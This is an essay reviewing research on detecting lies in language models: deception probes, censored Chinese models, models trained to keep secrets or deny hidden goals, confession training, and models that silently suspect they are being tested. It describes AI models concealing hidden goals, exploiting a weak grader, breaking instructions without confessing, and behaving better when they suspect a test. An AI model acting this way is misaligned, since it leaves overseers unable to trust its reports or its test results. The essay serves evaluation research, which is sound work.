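An evaluator who infers a model's beliefs from its behaviour or internal states can mistake an inability to report something for a lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, for example, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) showed models multiple-choice questions with a star beside each correct answer, then a question with a star beside a wrong one. When one question asked how best to record data about fish, the model chose the starred answer, "a graph", and argued that a graph suits quantitative measurements, without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled such explanations as lies.

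But they also point out that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the process that chose the answer. If so, the model invented a plausible reason but wasn't hiding the real one. People do this too, and we don't usually call them liars for it.

In a related test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then supplied a hint that could make it switch. Afterwards they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the output scores for this follow-up question separated switched answers from unswitched ones almost perfectly. So a hint's influence is sometimes accessible to the model. However, a model could also pass this test by working out the original question again, without any record of why it switched.

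MASK is less prone to this error because it usually takes the belief from what the model says, so the model must be able to report it. But MASK can make the opposite error. If the model's neutral answer leaves out or misstates the same thing as its answer under pressure, the two agree and the model passes.

This happens with models that developers have trained to censor a topic. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese open-weight models, mainly Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When asked directly about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly. MASK would record a consistent falsehood as the model's belief and inconsistent answers as no belief, so it would not classify either as lying.

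The researchers compared the models' answers with more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model and checked with another. Several changes made the answers to the 90 test questions more truthful, including showing the models examples of truthful answers on other subjects and fine-tuning them on general examples of honesty. No method removed all the false statements. Since the models had not been retrained on the facts, the improvement is good evidence that they had been withholding at least some of those facts.

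We can't tell from the study how common withholding is compared with the other causes. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the models answered with low factual accuracy, and they favored questions the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. Content that a model never reports would have had little chance of being included.

### Models that researchers trained to keep a secret

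Researchers can control what a model knows by giving it a secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built the secret-word and coded-instruction models that Karvonen and colleagues later used to test Activation Oracles. Cywiński and Ryd's team also trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to answer as if the user were a woman, or a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.

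A smaller language model then had to guess each secret. When a secret-keeping model was asked direct questions, the best method was to write the beginning of its reply and let it continue. This exposed the coded instruction or the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Tools that read the model's internal states also helped, but less. No method worked well on its own for the secret word.

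The internal tools did worse partly because a model can refuse a question about its secret without retrieving the secret. Its internal states during the refusal may then contain no trace of the secret, so a probe's failure to find one is weak evidence that the model has no secret.

For an earlier draft, the researchers had trained two kinds of model almost entirely on conversations related to the secret. This left such strong traces that the internal tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

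Models with hidden behaviours may not know their own secrets. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models with such behaviours and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They explain that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words as a reflex. Smith and Chughtai (2025) make the same point, and Hopkins and colleagues cite their example of a stick insect, which deceives birds without planning to.

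To build better test cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, that mention the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. They then gave the models whose secret was the user's gender new tasks that relied on that belief only indirectly. One model translated "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French using "je suis allée", the feminine form. The versions based on Qwen 3.6 used the trained gender in 78 per cent of these tasks. By comparison, the female version from Cywiński and colleagues assumed that the user was male 23 per cent of the time.

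This is better evidence of belief than a memorised denial, but it creates a selection problem that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher has to detect the lie in some way, so the test set contains only lies that at least one method can detect.

### Probes as deception detectors

A deception probe uses a model's internal states to predict whether the model is being deceptive. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal states of models instructed to be honest or deceptive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary ones.

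Cooney and colleagues repeated this work and found that the published code set the cut-off differently from how the paper described. The code used the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the ordinary replies, although the probe scored each reply by its average. Correcting the cut-off lowered the catch rate on one set of role-playing scenarios from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

They then tested this type of probe and two other detectors on prompted lies and on their secret-keeping models. One of the other two was a probe that read the model's state as it answered "did you lie?", and the second used the model's output scores for yes and no on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

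| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from setting the cut-offs on ordinary replies, since the first probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies. But even with the best possible cut-off, a probe with that AUC is too inaccurate to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

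A language model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours that model because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning mentioned the secret.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on seven models from the same project. They trained more powerful probes on about 153,000 conversations, using falsehoods that someone could identify from the conversation itself, then tested them on denials of a hidden goal. Counting their own Bird Labs model, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and only 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics.

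In the most convincing comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995, which would be impossible from the text alone. This is stronger evidence than most probe results provide that a probe can detect information specific to one model. However, each model had learned only about its own goal, so the probe may have detected a topic familiar from training. The Bird Labs result is some evidence against this explanation, because the probe rarely flagged the same model's denials to free users.

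However, the model's own output scores detected lies about as well as the probe did. The researchers also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". The median AUC was 0.913 for these scores and 0.908 for the probe. The models were therefore close to reporting the lie, even though their written answers denied the goal. We would expect this if the models were withholding the content, but not if the content never reached the output.

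Hollinsworth and colleagues think the mathematics model may not have believed it had the goal in the context of the question. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The explanation is plausible, and they found some support for it with Activation Oracles. But researchers should use it sparingly, because they could explain away any missed lie by saying the model didn't believe it was lying.

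Other tests give reasons for caution. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 trained probes and attributes 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompts used in training. The best single probe improved the AUC by only 0.032, but choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, each of five linear probes ranked lies and truths significantly the wrong way round on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

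### How often an alarm is right

AUC and balanced accuracy do not depend on how common lies are, but the meaning of an alarm does. Take an illustrative case in which 20 of 1,000 answers are lies, and a detector catches 95 per cent of lies and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of honest answers. It flags 19 lies and 49 honest answers, so only 19 of its 68 flags are right, or 28 per cent. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that are lies, $r$ the catch rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

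$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. It caught 56.8 per cent of false statements when the cut-off gave 2 per cent false alarms, but only 18.9 per cent when the cut-off gave 1 per cent. The table applies these and other rates to the same illustrative 1,000 answers.

| Rates | Lies caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Flags that are right (%) |
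|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 19 | 49 | 28 |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, as published | 19.2 | 9.8 | 66 |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, corrected | 14.6 | 9.8 | 60 |
| *AgentDecept*, 2% false alarms | 11.4 | 19.6 | 37 |
| *AgentDecept*, 1% false alarms | 3.8 | 9.8 | 28 |

The last two rows are rough estimates, because *AgentDecept* counts catches over whole tasks and false alarms over single turns. Still, they show that a stricter cut-off can make flags less trustworthy if it removes a larger share of the caught lies than of the false alarms. The probe also read the states of GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed tasks Gemini had carried out. The probe can therefore detect Gemini's false statements, but it can't show what Gemini knew when making them.

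A flag that is right 28 per cent of the time is still a good reason to look closer, because the answers it picks out are fourteen times as likely to be lies as the average answer, but it is not enough to conclude that the model lied.

### Asking the model whether it lied

The simplest way to detect a model's lies is to ask the model. In November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of methods for making models honest and detecting their lies. *AI Safety at the Frontier* says the comparison covered 32 deliberately dishonest models. According to the summary in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, simple methods worked best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27 to 65 per cent. When asked separately, the models classified their own statements as lies or truths with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88. Casademunt and colleagues similarly found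 that censored models judged their own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

These results suggest that models can report many of their lies once the question changes. The results don't show privileged access, because a model can notice a false claim in a transcript no matter who wrote it. In the tests by Hopkins and colleagues, models spotted lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had.

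Hopkins and colleagues also tried to improve such reports by fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using about 200,000 examples collected from eight families of models. On the types of lie used in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Qwen3-235B, a larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning.

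Poor labels may explain part of the failure. About a quarter of the labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them. In one type of case, a model that had agreed with a user may have been unsure and changed its answer by chance. A detector trained on such cases learns to recognise agreement rather than lies.

False confessions are also a problem, because a confession from a model that makes them is hardly better evidence than a denial. Cooney and colleagues put 22 questions about hidden objectives and related training to the standard Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed on four, saying, for example, that it had a goal it was not supposed to disclose. On questions about other hidden traits, Llama falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 per cent of the time, and two Qwen models did so at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

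### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to remove the incentive to conceal misconduct. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its normal answer and then a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer. OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards the model for turning itself in and lets it keep what it gained by misbehaving.

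In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the counts right, then reported in its confession that it had not complied.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess an average of 4.4 per cent of the time. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4 per cent is calculated over all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in half the tests, for example, it would have failed to confess to 8.8 per cent of the violations.

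According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. We should expect this if rewarding honesty leads a model to report what it was withholding, but not what it never represented or can't access. Since a model can be unaware of its mistakes, a confession that reports no problems doesn't show that the answer was right.

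OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. This is encouraging, though the experiments were small and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

Training a model to report can also change how it behaves. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. Deleting the words that this training had placed in its J-space, such as "honest" and "integrity", largely removed the improvement. The better behavior may be welcome, but an evaluator who wants to know how the original model behaves needs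 a way to question it without changing it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest persona in a separate set of added weights, which are switched off while the model writes its main answer. The persona can then review that answer. Training the persona therefore cannot have altered the behaviour it reviews.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

The clearest current example of a model leaving something important unsaid is when it suspects it is being tested. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the Jacobian lens during safety tests, though the model had not mentioned any suspicion. Deleting the directions for these words could bring out hidden malicious behaviour.

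Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar signs with natural language autoencoders. The descriptions of Claude's states suggested suspicion in 16 per cent of tests that gave it an opportunity for destructive action, 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench, a programming test, and less than 1 per cent of real conversations with users. Claude voiced suspicion much less often than the descriptions suggested it. Anthropic used these autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

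The low rate in real conversations shows that the autoencoder doesn't report suspicion of a test indiscriminately. But tests often look artificial, and the verbaliser might report suspicion because the state contains those artificial details, even if the model hadn't concluded that it was being tested. The verbaliser's descriptions are also often wrong. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* gives their accuracy as about 64 per cent for general topics and 24 per cent for specific quotations or numbers. The higher figure is probably the better guide here, because suspicion of a test is a general topic, but neither figure was measured on claims about suspicion.

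The deletion experiment is stronger evidence because it changed behaviour, provided that equally large edits to unrelated directions don't do the same.

A model that suspects it is being tested isn't dishonest for leaving that unsaid if nobody asks. If the evaluator asks and the model denies a suspicion that it admits in other conditions, it is withholding the suspicion and lying. If it denies the suspicion under every condition, the suspicion may be inaccessible to it, but the test result is in doubt either way.

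How much doubt depends on how often the model is suspicious. Let $q$ be the share of test runs in which it suspects a test, and let $s$ and $u$ be its rates of misbehaviour with and without suspicion. The measured rate $m$ is then

$$m = qs + (1-q)u$$

In ordinary use, models are rarely suspicious, so the rate that matters is $u$, the rate of misbehaviour when the model is not suspicious. Suppose the test finds misbehaviour in 2 per cent of runs, and the model always behaves well when it is suspicious. If it is suspicious in 16 per cent of runs, $u$ is 0.02/0.84, or about 2.4 per cent, which is close to the measured rate. If it is suspicious in 90 per cent of runs, $u$ is 20 per cent, ten times the measured rate. If it is always suspicious, the test gives no information about $u$. Even this calculation is optimistic, because models may be most suspicious in the most tempting scenarios.

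Suspicion can also make a model look less honest. If it treats a pressure prompt as fiction, it may play along with a false story without expecting to mislead anyone. MASK would count that as a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out silly scenarios and placeholder names such as "John Doe".

An evaluator could check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model may also behave differently if it recognises a test of a lie detector, so the detector may catch a different share of lies in use than it did in the test.

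### What an honesty report should state

A single honesty score hides most of these problems. A useful report would state:

1. What counts as a lie, and whether the model must hold the contrary belief in the same context. It should count evasions, refusals and omissions separately.
2. How the evaluators established the belief, how many neutral questions they asked, and how many examples they dropped because the answers were inconsistent.
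3. Whether the neutral answers could share the fault under test, as they do in censored models, and what other evidence the evaluators used.
4. Which ways of reporting they tried, including direct questions, different answer formats and output scores.
5. How many false answers they attribute to each of the four causes, and how many they could not classify.
6. The catch rate and false alarm rate of any lie detector at the cut-off they used, measured on kinds of lie absent from its training, and the share of flags they expect to be right.
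7. How often the model showed signs of suspecting a test, how they looked for those signs, how often the same method finds them in ordinary use, and the results for the runs without them.

For example, suppose evaluators ask a model 500 questions. It contradicts its neutral answer on 60, evades 140, has no stable belief on 50 and is consistent on 250. Of the 60 contradictions, 45 disappear when the evaluators remove the incentive, 5 come from a badly placed cut-off, and 10 remain unexplained. The evaluators could then report that the model withheld the truth on at least 45 questions, or 9 per cent, whereas simply comparing answers would have given a lie rate of 12 per cent.
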